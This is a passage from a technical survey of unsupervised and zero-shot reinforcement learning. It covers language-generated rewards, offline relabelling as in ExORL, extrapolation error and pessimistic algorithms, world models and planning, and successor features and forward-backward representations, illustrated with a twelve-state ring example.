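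The formula can also give a perfect score to a useless reward. A reward of 1 for every step gets one if no stored trajectory is longer than the expert's, because the tolerance raises λ just above every return. An easy precaution is to discard any candidate whose return per step barely varies across the stored trajectories.

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (2026) found that reward code written in one attempt often contains syntax errors or variables that don't exist, so its method generates several candidates and keeps the valid ones. Duplicates are harder to find by reading the code, since very different programs can compute the same reward. *Text2Touch* (2025), which compared 2,000 generated rewards for a robot hand with touch sensors, recorded the correlation between a candidate and a baseline reward. The same calculation can compare two candidates on stored transitions. A correlation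 of 1 means that one is a rescaled or shifted copy of the other on this data, so there is usually no reason to train on both.

### Applying language to stored experience

If a family of policies already exists, a description can select a policy without any new training. Sikchi, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLZero*, do this in three steps. A video model first generates a short clip of the behaviour described in a prompt. An image-matching network then finds the stored observation most similar to each frame. Finally, an FB model, trained mostly on data from RND exploration, receives the reward

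r(s) = (share of the matched clip spent in s)/(share of the stored data in s)

Suppose the clip matches states 2, 3, 4 and 3 of an evenly explored ring. The reward is 0.5 × 12 = 6 in state 3, 3 in states 2 and 4, and zero elsewhere. The reward doesn't depend on the order of the frames, so "stand up, then lie down" would give the same reward as the reverse.

Sikchi and colleagues tried 25 prompts on four simulated bodies. GPT-4o, a language model used as the judge, rated RLZero above a baseline policy in 83 per cent of comparisons. The figure for GenRL, which trains a new policy for each prompt, was 77 per cent. That gap is small given that the judge was automated, but RLZero took about 25 seconds per prompt, while GenRL took three to five hours. Some failures came from clips that didn't show the requested behaviour. Others came from the matching, which could match the background instead of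 the body or confuse the walker's head with its legs. Every frame has a nearest match, however bad, so RLZero returns a policy even for an impossible request. The best way to notice such a failure is to look at the matched frames.

*InterEvolve* (Xu, Bian and colleagues, 2026) combines an FB model with the loop of writing and revising rewards. A language model writes a program with several stages, such as approaching a box, gripping it and carrying it, each with its own reward and a condition for moving on. The FB model turns the current stage's reward into a task vector, so testing a candidate takes a batch of simulated runs instead of a training run. An optimiser adjusts the numbers in the program, and the language model revises its structure.

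Before the search begins, a parser turns the request into a list of pass-or-fail criteria, which then stay fixed so that the language model can't make the task easier. A new program replaces the current best only if its advantage exceeds the variation between repeated tests. Over eight kinds of task for a humanoid robot, the success rates were:

| Reward program | Success |
|---|---|
| Written by a person | 8.0% |
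| Written by a person, numbers optimised | 18.0% |
| Language model's first attempt | 32.2% |
| First attempt, numbers optimised | 34.6% |
| Revised by InterEvolve | 86.5% |

Success means meeting every criterion in the same run. This strict standard is needed because a robot that stood still met 49 per cent of the criteria on average. Success fell to 44.7 per cent when each program had only one stage. Every row of the table used the same policies, so the early failures came from the rewards rather than a lack of skill. But the FB model had learned from recordings of people handling objects, and data from free exploration might not contain such skills. Kicking a box, which was rare in the recordings, remained the hardest task.

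### Naming the task after the trajectory

Researchers can also start from behaviour and infer what task it accomplished. Bendib and colleagues represent the task numerically, as task vectors computed from pieces of trajectories. DIAYN's discriminator can be used to identify the skill most likely to have produced an expert's states. Eysenbach and colleagues used this method to make the half-cheetah imitate four expert behaviours, and it succeeded at all but the handstand.

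Sikchi and colleagues did something similar with language. They ran policies for random task vectors, encoded videos of the resulting behaviour in a form comparable with text, and trained a small network to recover the task vector from the encoding. A prompt could then select a policy without the generated clip. This was less accurate, and the win rate on the walker fell from 91 to 66 per cent.

The method could in principle extend to agents that use software. If an agent clicked around a shop's website and ended on the returns page, a language model could name the task "find the returns policy". Tasks named this way are always achievable, because the agent has already done them. But they are limited to what the agent happened to do, and the names can make failures look intentional, for example if a robot falls over and the model labels the behaviour "lie down".

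Training on such a task requires a test of whether a new attempt has succeeded. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) builds such tests for office software, although for tasks stated in advance. Language models draft the tests from the task and a few first attempts, then try them on correct, faulty and borderline examples. They accept a repair to a test only if the test still correctly judges every example it got right before. For 82 per cent of pairs of attempts, the tests did not reverse the order given by the benchmark's own grader. Feng and colleagues used the tests to revise and select an agent's work, not to train the agent. Language models also labelled the examples, so the repairs would not correct a consistent mistake in the labels.

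### Distinguishable, describable or wanted

Candidate rewards need not match what anyone wants, because a discriminator favours behaviour that is easy to tell apart and a language model favours goals that are easy to describe. Eysenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a slight difference between states is enough to distinguish two skills. Meier and Mujika measured the effect by estimating how much information a robot's forward speed gives about its skill. For the ant, the estimate was 0.07 with DIAYN and 1.33 with their own method, so the differences between DIAYN's skills had almost nothing to do with forward speed.

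One response is to show the discriminator only the features that matter. DIAYN's figure rose to 1.12 when the discriminator saw only the ant's horizontal velocity. This works well, but only because a person has decided that movement matters. Another response, suggested by VISR, is that the individual skills don't have to be desirable if their features can be combined into the desired reward. The median of 9 on Atari shows that this often fails.

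Language comes closer to people's wishes, but *Reward-Zero* (2026) lists several problems: descriptions that don't fit the agent's observations, hidden biases in the generated rewards, and rewards that the agent can exploit. The InterEvolve results suggest that people have difficulty writing rewards too, since theirs did worst. Xu and colleagues respond by keeping the test of success separate from the reward. This catches a badly written reward but not a misunderstood request, because the success criteria and the reward come from the same sentence.

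The objection is therefore strongest against methods that run with no human input. Nearly all the more successful examples had some, such as a choice of velocities, a cropped life counter, an expert trajectory or a list of criteria. These inputs take far less work than writing a reward for every task, but the designer's preferences enter through them, so they deserve as much scrutiny as a handwritten reward.

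## Training a separate policy for each candidate reward

The simplest way to use a candidate reward after exploration is to relabel a copy of every stored transition with that reward, then train a policy on the relabelled data with an offline algorithm. Yarats, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Change the Algorithm, Change the Data*, call this procedure ExORL, short for exploratory data for offline reinforcement learning. Each further candidate needs only another round of relabelling and training. Relabelling takes one evaluation of the reward function per transition, so training accounts for nearly all the computation.

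Relabelling fails if nobody can write the reward as a function and the agent can discover it only by acting. For this case, *Accelerating Exploration with Unlabeled Prior Data* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) fits a reward model to the agent's new experience, then labels each old transition with the model's prediction plus an RND bonus for unfamiliarity. The bonus encourages the agent to visit stored states whose reward it hasn't yet observed. In simulated mazes and manipulation tasks, the agent largely matched one given the true labels. Without the bonus, it did poorly in the mazes. The method needs fresh interaction for every reward, so it loses part of the benefit of collecting data first.

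### Values for actions that are not in the data

An offline algorithm usually learns a Q-function by moving each estimate towards a target:

target for Q(s, a) = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over every action a′ available in the next state, including actions the agent never took there. The data contains no outcomes for those actions in that state, so the network's output for them is a guess. If the guess is too high, the policy favours the action and the target carries the error back to earlier states, whereas a low guess does little harm because the policy avoids the action. *B3C* (2025) calls this extrapolation error. *Beyond Static Datasets* (2026) adds that computing estimates from other estimates often makes the problem worse, and that the learner gets no corrective feedback from the environment.

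The six stored transitions on the ring of twelve states show the effect. Under goal 9, the stored move left from state 10 has a true value of 5.26, and the stored moves from states 9 and 11 have true values of 4.74. No stored transition goes right from state 10. Suppose a network assigns that move a value of 8. The targets then raise the values of the moves from states 9 and 11 to 0.9 × 8 = 7.2, and the value of the move left from state 10 to 1 + 0.9 × 7.2 = 7.48. Since 8 is still higher, the policy goes right from state 10 to state 11, comes back and repeats this forever without receiving any reward. Further training on the same six transitions cannot correct the estimate of 8.

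Pessimistic methods counter this by penalising departures from the data. TD3+BC, for example, trains its policy π to minimise

−w · Q(s, π(s)) + (π(s) − a)²

where a is the recorded action. Suppose actions range from −1 to 1, the recorded action is 0.2, and the estimated value rises by 1 for each unit of action. The Q-function alone would push the policy to 1. With w = 0.5, the loss is lowest at 0.45, so the policy improves on the record but stays close to it.

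Conservative Q-learning (CQL) changes the values instead. Jeen, Bewley and Cullen (2023), in *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning from Low Quality Data*, give its penalty in a form equivalent to

α · (log Σ exp Q(s, a′) − Q(s, a))

where the sum runs over all actions and a is again the recorded one. In state 10 the penalty is 0.99α, and reducing it means lowering the value of going right and raising the value of going left. If the value of going right fell to 4 and the other stayed at 7.48, the penalty would drop to 0.03α and have almost no further effect.

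A third method, CRR, imitates recorded actions except those with low estimated values. All three methods work best when the recorded actions were good. An agent that explored for novelty chose its actions without regard to the candidate reward, so staying close to those actions may prevent the policy from improving.

### The ExORL experiments

Yarats and colleagues tested how much pessimism exploratory data requires. They collected data with random actions and with the eight exploration methods from URLB. Each standard dataset held 1 million transitions, or 1,000 episodes. After relabelling the data, they trained policies with plain imitation, TD3+BC, CRR, CQL and TD3. TD3 is designed for agents that can still act in the environment while they learn, and its only built-in pessimism is taking the lower of two Q-estimates. They trained each policy for 500,000 steps, tested it on ten episodes,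 and averaged the results over ten random seeds.

Plain TD3 usually beat the algorithms designed for offline use. The best results matched or exceeded those of ordinary training with the reward on balancing a pole and reaching with the Jaco arm. They fell well short on making the cheetah run, probably because exploration had missed the fast gaits. For the walker, a single dataset with three sets of reward labels produced policies that nearly solved standing and walking but did less well at running.

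Yarats and colleagues suggest that varied data makes extrapolation less severe and lets the learner join pieces of different trajectories more freely. Their tuning may also have helped TD3. They chose the algorithms' settings on data from an agent learning to make the cheetah run, then used them on exploratory data. For CQL, they settled on α = 0.01, the lowest value they tried. Tuning on exploratory data might have narrowed the gap.

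They also compared exploratory data with the data that an agent had stored while learning one task. For the walker, that task was standing. They trained TD3 on each dataset and measured performance on standing, walking, running and flipping. Average performance was 106 per cent higher with the exploratory data. This figure mainly measures transfer, because three of the four tests were new to the single-task agent. The comparison also used TD3 on the single-task data, although TD3+BC performed best on it.

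Yarats and colleagues mixed exploratory data with single-task data, keeping the total at 1 million transitions and varying the exploratory share. On the transfer tasks, TD3 did nearly as well with 25 per cent exploratory data as with 100 per cent. On the original task, TD3 needed only a fairly small exploratory share to match TD3+BC trained on single-task data alone. TD3+BC and plain imitation gained much less from the mixture, perhaps because no single behaviour fits data from several sources. Adding an exploration bonus to the task reward during collection was less reliable than mixing the two kinds of data. The resulting data transferred from standing to walking, but not from running forwards to running backwards.

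On the Jaco arm, random actions produced better data than any of the eight exploration methods. The exploration methods kept the arm in unusual positions outside the workspace, where the reward is low, while random actions kept the hand near its starting position. More varied data therefore helps only if it includes the states that matter for the reward.

Larger datasets generally gave better policies. On the walker, Yarats and colleagues varied the dataset size from 100,000 to 10 million transitions. DIAYN collected the best data at small sizes and ICM at large ones, while the gains for running began to level off near 10 million. Discarding the early part of ICM's data made the results worse, so later exploration did not replace the early data.

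### When pessimism still matters

Jeen and colleagues found that CQL beat TD3 overall when they used less data. They drew 100,000 transitions at random from each of three kinds of ExORL dataset (RND, DIAYN and random actions) and tested policies on 17 tasks in four environments. Yarats and colleagues had found TD3 best at every size down to 100,000 transitions, but only on the walker with data from ICM. The two results don't show exactly when CQL becomes better than TD3, so it makes sense to try both on a small dataset.

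FB, which trains many policies together, also suffers from this error. Jeen and colleagues found that its predicted values in a maze rose as the data became smaller or less varied, even though the actual returns were poor. When they removed every leftward action from a maze dataset, ordinary FB reached neither of two goals, although the remaining data contained enough information to reach both. A version with a CQL-style penalty reached both.

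With the full datasets, the penalty barely changed FB's overall score on RND data, from 389 to 390, but raised its score on random data from 111 to 131. This supports the main finding of Yarats and colleagues that large, varied datasets need little pessimism, at least in these environments.

The arm has remained difficult for later methods. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained six kinds of policy family on RND data. Their average scores ranged from 555 to 918 for walking, but from 2 to 108 for reaching the top right with the arm. These tests used different learners from ExORL, so the data may not be the only cause of the low arm scores.

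Extrapolation error can be detected without running the policy. If rewards never exceed 1 and γ = 0.99, no true value can exceed 100, so any higher estimate is wrong. Smaller errors can stay below the limit. On the ring, for example, the limit is 10, so this check misses the erroneous guess of 8. Running the policy for a few episodes and comparing its discounted return with the value predicted at the start is a more sensitive check. If predicted values keep rising while returns stay flat, that is a reason to add pessimism or collect more data.

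### Choosing among several datasets

An agent that learns several skills while exploring can store each skill's data separately, then use relabelling to find the skill that best fits a candidate reward. In *Unsupervised Data Generation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train ten policies whose state distributions are as far apart as possible and store each policy's data in its own buffer. Given a reward, they relabel all ten buffers, pick the one with the highest average return and train only on that buffer.

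The training algorithm, MOPO, learns a model of the transitions and subtracts an estimate of the model's error from the reward. He et al. prove a lower bound on the return of the resulting policy. The bound gets worse the further the data's occupancy is from the best policy's, so a buffer with a closer occupancy is preferable.

They tested this on a simulated four-legged ant that had to walk in one of six directions. Averaged over the six directions, the return was 1,150 with the best single buffer, 1,189 with a mixture of the best two, and 709 with a mixture of all ten. The full mixture was worst in every direction. The two-buffer mixture gave a higher return than the single buffer in three directions and a lower one in the other three, so using one or two buffers makes little difference here.

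Two differences may explain why broader data helped in ExORL but not here. Much of the ant's full mixture showed it walking in directions irrelevant to the task, and the learner was MOPO rather than TD3. He and colleagues say it is unclear whether their approach works with algorithms that don't learn a model. They also measured diversity only by the ant's position on the ground, which assumes that future rewards will depend on position.

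Choosing a buffer by its average return can pick the wrong one. Suppose a reward on the ring gives 1 for entering state 3 and 0.1 for entering state 8, 9 or 10. A buffer whose trajectories stay among states 8, 9 and 10 averages 0.1 per step. Another that passes through state 3 once every 20 steps averages only 0.05, but the learner can use its data to learn to step on and off state 3, which earns 0.5 per step. Comparing the best trajectory in each buffer, as well as the average, would help to catch this error. *Fewer May Be Better* (2025) takes a related approach, selecting a subset of a single dataset before offline training.

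### One world model for many rewards

Relabelling and training as in ExORL makes each policy learn the consequences of actions again from the same transitions. A world model avoids this repetition because it predicts those consequences without reference to any reward. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, used this idea in Plan2Explore. After exploration, they handle each new reward as follows:

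1. Label the stored sequences with the reward.
2. Train a small network to predict the reward from the world model's internal state.
3. Generate imagined trajectories with the world model, starting from stored observations, and train a new policy on the predicted rewards.
4. Run the policy in the environment.

Sekar and colleagues tested Plan2Explore on 20 control tasks with camera images, using three seeds. It performed nearly as well as Dreamer, an agent with the same kind of world model that received the task reward while collecting data, and beat it at making a one-legged robot hop. They also trained a world model on data from a cheetah learning to run forwards. As in ExORL, data collected for one task transferred badly to others. Policies trained inside that model could run forwards but failed at running backwards and at flipping in either direction, while Plan2Explore did well on all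 four tasks.

Later work uses the same training order at larger scale. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) first trains a world model to predict video from actions, then learns a reward model and improves a policy entirely on imagined trajectories. The policy starts by imitating the dataset, so the method benefits from data that shows purposeful behaviour. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) trains its world model on robot behaviour unrelated to the final tasks and uses a vision-language model to supply rewards.

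A world model can also extrapolate wrongly, predicting success for an action absent from the recorded data. A policy trained on such predictions will learn to favour those actions. MOPO's penalty is one safeguard, and the 2026 robot system filters out imagined trajectories classified as unreliable.

The other way to use a world model is planning, which *World Models* (2026) distinguishes from training a policy on imagined trajectories. At each decision, a planner simulates many action sequences, takes the first action of a good one and plans again. Planning needs no new policy for each reward, but it makes every decision slower. *Towards Zero-Shot Task Transfer with Neurosymbolic World Models* (2026) uses tree search for new tasks and, for selected hard ones, further training on imagined trajectories.

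*Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data* (Sobal, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared planning with five methods that train policies without a reward, using 23 datasets from two simple navigation environments. Four of the methods learn to reach any given goal, and the fifth, HILP, learns to move in any direction in a learned feature space. The planner, PLDM, encodes states as short lists of numbers and chooses actions that minimise the total predicted distance to the goal.

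With 3 million good transitions in a pair of connected rooms, planning was the worst method, succeeding in 80 per cent of trials against 86 to 100 per cent for the others. Its advantages appeared in harder conditions:

- When no stored trajectory passed through the door between the rooms, planning succeeded in 34 per cent of trials and the goal-reaching methods in 8 to 26 per cent. HILP still reached 100 per cent.
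- With only a few thousand transitions, planning succeeded nearly half the time, more than any other method.
- After training on five maze layouts, only planning reliably solved new layouts.
- When the task changed from reaching a point to avoiding a pursuer, planning needed only a change of sign in its objective, and it escaped more often than HILP.

These results favour planning when data is scarce or the environment changes. They don't show whether planning beats a policy trained separately for each reward, because Sobal and colleagues did not test such policies. Their environments were also much simpler than those with a many-jointed robot.

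### The cost of one policy per reward

Yarats and colleagues report that training each policy took about two hours on one graphics processor (GPU). Jeen and colleagues report about four hours per policy on a newer GPU, with twice as many training steps. On the same hardware, they trained a whole FB family for one environment in about four hours, and a pessimistic version in twelve.

The table uses four hours per separate policy and twelve hours per family. It also accounts for trying four settings of the algorithm and testing each final policy in ten episodes of 1,000 steps.

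| Candidates | Separate policies, one setting | Separate policies, four settings | One family, four settings | Test steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 GPU-hours | 80 GPU-hours | 48 GPU-hours | 50,000 |
| 50 | 200 GPU-hours | 800 GPU-hours | 48 GPU-hours | 500,000 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 GPU-hours | 80,000 GPU-hours | 48 GPU-hours | 50 million |

With five candidates, separate training is the sensible default. It takes less than a day on one GPU with one setting, and each policy can be checked and retrained without affecting the others. Fifty candidates take just over a day on eight GPUs with one setting, or about four days with four. Separate training is still reasonable at that scale if the list is final and performance matters more than computing time. With 5,000 candidates and four settings, eight GPUs would take about 14 months.

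With more than three candidate rewards, training one family of policies takes less computing time than training a separate policy for each. The reason to train separately is that it may produce better policies. On the small ExORL datasets, ordinary FB scored about 80 per cent as high as TD3, although the pessimistic versions of FB beat CQL. On narrower datasets from agents trained for one task, CQL beat every version of FB. Separate training also delays the response to a new reward by several hours, which rules it out if users will keep naming new tasks.

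Testing may become the bottleneck before training does. Testing 100 candidates takes a million steps, as many as the original exploration, and testing every candidate in a family takes just as many. Choosing among four settings by running the policies would multiply this by four. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents TOReL, a method that chooses settings from stored data instead. Storage is a minor concern, since 5,000 policy networks of the size used in ExORL would take only about 22 gigabytes.

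Planning shifts computation from training to use. In experiments by Sobal and colleagues, a 200-step episode took 13.44 seconds with planning and 0.12 seconds with a trained policy. At that rate, four hours of computing is enough for about 1,080 planned episodes. If these figures carried over to other environments, planning would take less total computing time for a reward used in a few hundred episodes, and training a separate policy would take less for one used in many thousands. Planning would also limit the agent to about 15 decisions per second.

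When the environment's source code is available, a language model may be able to write the policy directly. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave the code to Codex, a coding agent, which wrote control programs and revised them using feedback or stored data. The programs matched or outperformed conventional reinforcement learning on a range of benchmarks, with far less experience. This could greatly reduce the experience needed to produce a separate policy for each reward in simulated environments, but a physical robot's surroundings have no source code.

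## Training one family of policies for all rewards at once

The policies in the family share one network, so a new reward requires only a new task vector z instead of more training. Researchers sometimes call such a family a behavioural foundation model. The two main ways to build one, successor features and the forward-backward representation (FB), both rely on a fixed policy's return being linear in the reward.

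### Successor features

Suppose the reward for entering a state s is a weighted sum of d features, r(s) = φ(s) · z. The weights are the same at every step, so they come out of the expected return:

Q(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ₊₁) · z] = ψ(s, a) · z, where ψ(s, a) = E[Σ γᵗ φ(sₜ₊₁)]

The d numbers in ψ are the policy's successor features. Each is the expected discounted total of one feature after the agent takes action a in state s and then follows the policy. Given ψ, the agent can score the policy on any reward of this form with d multiplications.

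Successor features obey a Bellman equation, with the features in place of the reward:

ψ(s, a) = E[φ(s′) + γ ψ(s′, a′)]

The agent can learn ψ from stored transitions by moving each estimate towards φ(s′) + γψ(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the policy's action there.

An early way to use successor features was to store them for a list of policies. Given a new z, the agent computes ψ · z for every stored policy and every action, then takes the action with the highest result. Di Ventura and colleagues describe this rule, which is called generalised policy improvement. If the predictions are exact, it does at least as well as every policy on the list. Suppose an agent is in state 5 of the ring, with one feature per state and stored policies for goals 0 and 6. The reward is 1 at state 0 and 0.9 at state 6. The agent predicts a return of 3.45 from the first policy and 4.74 from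 the second, so it goes to state 6. The search takes longer as the list grows, and it may find nothing good if no stored policy suits the reward.

Universal successor features replace the list with a family indexed by z. The network ψ takes z as an input, and the policy is

π_z(s) = the action a that maximises ψ(s, a, z) · z

This definition is circular, because ψ defines the policy π_z and must also describe how that policy behaves. When both conditions hold, ψ · z is the true Q-function of π_z for the reward φ · z, and π_z always takes the action with the highest value under this Q-function. Changing an action therefore cannot improve π_z, so in an MDP it is optimal.

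In training, the program draws a stored transition and a task vector from the prior, then reduces the error in the Bellman equation. Touati, Rapin and Ollivier (2023), in *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?*, got better results by comparing only the weighted sums:

(ψ(s, a, z) · z − φ(s′) · z − γ ψ̄(s′, a′, z) · z)²

The bar marks a slowly updated copy of the network, which keeps the target stable. This loss trains the prediction used to select actions, but not predictions of how π_z would perform under other rewards.

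Once the reward is specified, least squares on the stored states gives its task vector, z = E[φφᵀ]⁻¹ E[φ r]. The features φ must be obtained separately.

### Two features on the ring

Touati and colleagues use a cycle of states to show how much the features matter. One feature per state would handle every goal, but a state's horizontal and vertical positions are enough:

φ(s) = (cos 2πs/12, sin 2πs/12)

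If the data covers all twelve states equally, the square of each feature averages 1/2 and the product of the two features averages zero, so the formula for z reduces to 2E[φ r].

For goal 3, φ(3) = (0, 1) and one state in twelve has a reward, so z = 2 × (0, 1)/12 = (0, 1/6). The fitted reward is 0.167 in state 3, 0.144 in states 2 and 4, and −0.167 in state 9. In state 0, the vertical entry of ψ is 8.87 for going right and 6.68 for going left. Multiplying by 1/6 gives 1.48 and 1.11, so the agent goes right. It reaches state 3 in three steps and then steps on and off it, which is the best policy for this goal. The predicted return of 1.48 is far below the true 4.26 because the true reward is not a weighted sum of the two features, but the predictions still rank the actions correctly.

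Now suppose the reward is 1 at state 0 and 0.9 at state 6. These states lie on opposite sides of the ring, so their contributions nearly cancel:

z = 2 × ((1, 0) + 0.9 × (−1, 0))/12 = (1/60, 0)

The fitted reward is highest in state 0 and lowest in state 6, so an agent in state 5 walks five steps to state 0, away from the reward next to it in state 6. Its return is 0.9⁴/(1 − 0.9²) = 3.45. Stepping in and out of state 6 would have earned 0.9/(1 − 0.9²) = 4.74, so the agent gets about 73 per cent of the best value. If the two rewards are equal, z = (0, 0) and every action scores zero, so the agent has no guidance.

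Adding two more features, the cosine and sine of 4πs/12, fixes both cases, because the new cosine peaks at both state 0 and state 6. But equal rewards at states 0, 4 and 8 then give z = 0. With each further pair of features, a more intricate reward gives z = 0 instead, until there are enough features to describe every reward on the ring.

A poor fit between the reward and φ · z is a warning sign, but the policy may still be good. The two original features capture only 17 per cent of the squared reward for goal 3, yet the policy is perfect. For the rewards of 1 and 0.9, they capture 0.1 per cent. A designer should distrust the policy when the fit is that poor, but at 17 per cent has to run the policy to find out whether it works.

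### Factorising the visits

FB learns the features and the policies' long-term behaviour from a single criterion. Let M(s, a, s⁺) be the discounted number of future visits to state s⁺ that the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows π_z. With ρ(s⁺) as the share of the data in state s⁺, FB looks for two networks such that

M(s, a, s⁺) = F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺)

The forward network F summarises where the agent will go, and the backward network B summarises how to reach a state. Each outputs d numbers. The policy π_z takes the action that maximises F(s, a, z) · z.

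Touati and Ollivier prove that an exact factorisation gives an optimal policy for every bounded reward. The Q-function of π_z for a reward r is the sum of visits times rewards. Substituting the factorisation gives

Q(s, a) = Σ F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) ρ(s⁺) r(s⁺) = F(s, a, z) · z_r, where z_r = E[B(s⁺) r(s⁺)]

The average in z_r is over the stored data. If the agent uses z_r as its task vector, its Q-function is F(s, a, z_r) · z_r, which is the quantity its policy maximises. The policy is therefore greedy for its own Q-function, which makes it optimal, as with successor features. Unlike the argument for successor features, this one does not assume that the reward is a weighted sum of given features.

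The ring has a simple exact solution. Let B(s⁺) be a list of twelve numbers, with 12 in the position for s⁺ and zeros elsewhere, and let F(s, a, z) list the expected visits to each state. Then z_r is the list of the twelve rewards. This solution compresses nothing, so FB is useful only if much shorter lists can do almost as well.

The training loss comes from a recursion for the visits. An action produces one visit to s⁺ if the next state s′ is s⁺, plus γ times the visits expected from s′ onwards. Squaring the error in this recursion and multiplying out gives

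loss = E[(F(s, a, z) · B(s⁺) − γ F̄(s′, a′, z) · B̄(s⁺))²] − 2 E[F(s, a, z) · B(s′)] + constant

The first term pairs each stored transition with an unrelated stored state s⁺ and makes the estimate before the move agree with the discounted estimate after it. Setting F = B = 0 would satisfy this term, but the second term rules that out by raising the estimate for the state the agent actually entered. Training doesn't require s⁺ and s′ to coincide, which would almost never happen with continuous states.

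Doubling F and halving B would leave every estimate unchanged, so a penalty keeps the entries of B uncorrelated and of unit size. Touati and colleagues also add a term that prioritises the accuracy of F · z, as in their loss for successor features. If actions are continuous, a separate policy network learns to pick the action with the highest F · z.

The loss is a poor measure of progress because it includes an unknown constant and its targets change during training. FB's predicted visits are easier to check by comparing them with the states a policy actually visits in a few test runs.

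### What a finite dimension leaves out

Each entry of z_r is the average product of the reward and one of the d numbers in B, so any part of the reward that is uncorrelated with all of them disappears. Touati and colleagues point out that, with a finite d, FB guarantees exact optimality only for rewards that are weighted sums of the entries of B. Successor features have the same kind of limit. The two methods are closely related, since any exact FB solution contains a set of successor features, with F as ψ and a rescaled B as φ. The practical advantage of FB is that a designer can increase d without inventing another criterion for the features.

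*Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach, 2026) proves that an exact factorisation in a finite environment needs a dimension d at least as large as the number of state-action pairs, because the full table of visits contains that many independent rows. The ring would need 24 dimensions, or 12 if rewards depend only on the state entered. Continuous environments need infinitely many, so no network with a finite output can represent the exact solution.

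Zheng and colleagues also prove that, for any smaller d, some rewards produce arbitrarily large errors in the predicted optimal values. In the two-feature ring, for example, if states 0 and 6 each give a reward of 1,000, the predicted value is zero everywhere, but an agent in state 1 could collect more than 5,000. Low-dimensional policies can still be good, though. The predicted values for goal 3 are also wrong, but its policy is perfect.

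Touati and Ollivier's guarantee for approximate solutions is too loose to predict how well a policy will perform in practice. If F · B estimates M/ρ with an average error of at most ε from every starting state and action, and rewards are no larger than 1, the policy falls short of the optimal return by at most 3ε/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, returns are at most 100, and guaranteeing a loss below 10 requires ε to be below about 0.033. Since M/ρ averages 100, the error must be less than about one part in 3,000.

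Knowing something about future rewards makes the problem easier. For example, if rewards will depend only on the agent's position, B can take position alone as its input while F still takes the whole state. Touati and Ollivier did this in the game *Ms. Pac-Man*, where F received the image and B only the character's coordinates. With a large enough d, the family covers every reward that is a function of position, including those that are not weighted sums of the coordinates.

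Di Ventura and colleagues computed the exact errors of FB and universal successor features for different values of d in a grid of four rooms with 104 states. As d grew, successor features could represent more rewards and FB could factorise the visits more accurately, but the error from generalising across task vectors increased in both methods. Their total errors ended up similar in size but came from different sources.

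### The first broad comparison

Before 2022, researchers had tested FB mainly on reaching goals in a few environments. Touati and colleagues compared it with successor features built on ten different kinds of feature. Their 13 tasks were reaching goals in a maze and four movements each for a walker, a cheetah and a quadruped. They trained each method on three ExORL datasets, except APS, which could use only its own data, and ran every setting with ten random seeds. They specified the robots' tasks with 10,000 states and their rewards, and set d to 50, or 100 in the maze.

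The baseline was offline TD3, trained separately for each task on the same data with the true reward. FB averaged 81 per cent of TD3's score, and successor features with Laplacian features averaged 74 per cent. Only these two methods did well across all tasks and datasets. On data from RND exploration, FB reached 85 per cent.

Laplacian features change as little as possible from one state to the next, while a penalty keeps them distinct. On the ring, these are exactly the cosine and sine of position, apart from a constant. The maze shows why other features failed even when they described the state well. Its state is a pair of coordinates, so an autoencoder, which learns to reconstruct the state, gains nothing by transforming them. But a weighted sum of coordinates can only reward moving in a particular direction, not stopping at a particular place.

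The comparison also suggests why compressing long-term state visits works better than compressing single-step transitions. In a physical system, the next state is almost the same as the current one, so a table of one-step transitions is close to the identity matrix, which has no good low-dimensional approximation. Over many steps, small differences add up and the main patterns become clearer.

A similar effect appears on the ring when the agent chooses left or right by coin toss. A matrix's singular values measure how much each pattern contributes to it. In the one-step table, the pattern that alternates between odd and even states has a singular value of 1, compared with 0.87 for the cosine and sine. In the table of discounted visits with γ = 0.9, the alternating pattern falls to 0.5 and the cosine and sine rise to 3.9. Long-term prediction therefore favours the cosine and sine, the two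 features that work for every single goal.

The 81 per cent figure need not mean good behaviour, because TD3 itself did badly on some of the data, especially one quadruped dataset. All the environments were also deterministic, so the results may differ where outcomes depend partly on chance.

### Does FB training settle down?

Besides the limits on dimension, Zheng and colleagues raise a problem with training. Ordinary value learning for a fixed policy converges because each update shrinks the distance to the correct values by a factor of γ. FB's update lacks this property because changing F also changes the policy whose visits F is supposed to predict. The usual convergence proof therefore doesn't apply to FB, and Zheng and colleagues leave open whether it converges.

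FB was tested in an environment with three states and three actions, small enough to calculate the right answers. After 100,000 training steps, its estimates of visits still had an error of 0.04, and its policies differed measurably from the optimal ones. Multiplying a reward by a positive number or adding a constant should leave the best policy unchanged, but FB's predictions did not change as they should when rewards were changed in these ways. This error was small, at 0.0001, and need not change any action.

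Their alternative, one-step FB, removes the circularity. F no longer takes z as an input, and it predicts visits under the policy that collected the data. The loss takes the next action a′ from the dataset instead of from π_z. A policy network then learns to maximise F(s, a) · z, with a penalty for deviating from the recorded actions. In the three-state test, the errors fell below 10⁻⁷ within 40,000 steps. But Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that this is an easier target, because the right answer no longer depends on the policies being trained.

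The drawback is that each policy is only one round of improvement better than the behaviour in the data. Suppose the data on the ring comes from an agent that nearly always moved right. For goal 3, an agent in state 5 should go left twice. But F is calculated as if the agent will turn round and go right again after one step left, so going right all the way looks better. The resulting policy takes ten steps instead of two and earns 43 per cent of the best return. If the data had come from an agent that chose each move by coin toss, the policy would go in the correct direction for every goal. Di Ventura and colleagues note more generally that one-step FB is not guaranteed to produce optimal policies, even if the data covers every state and action.

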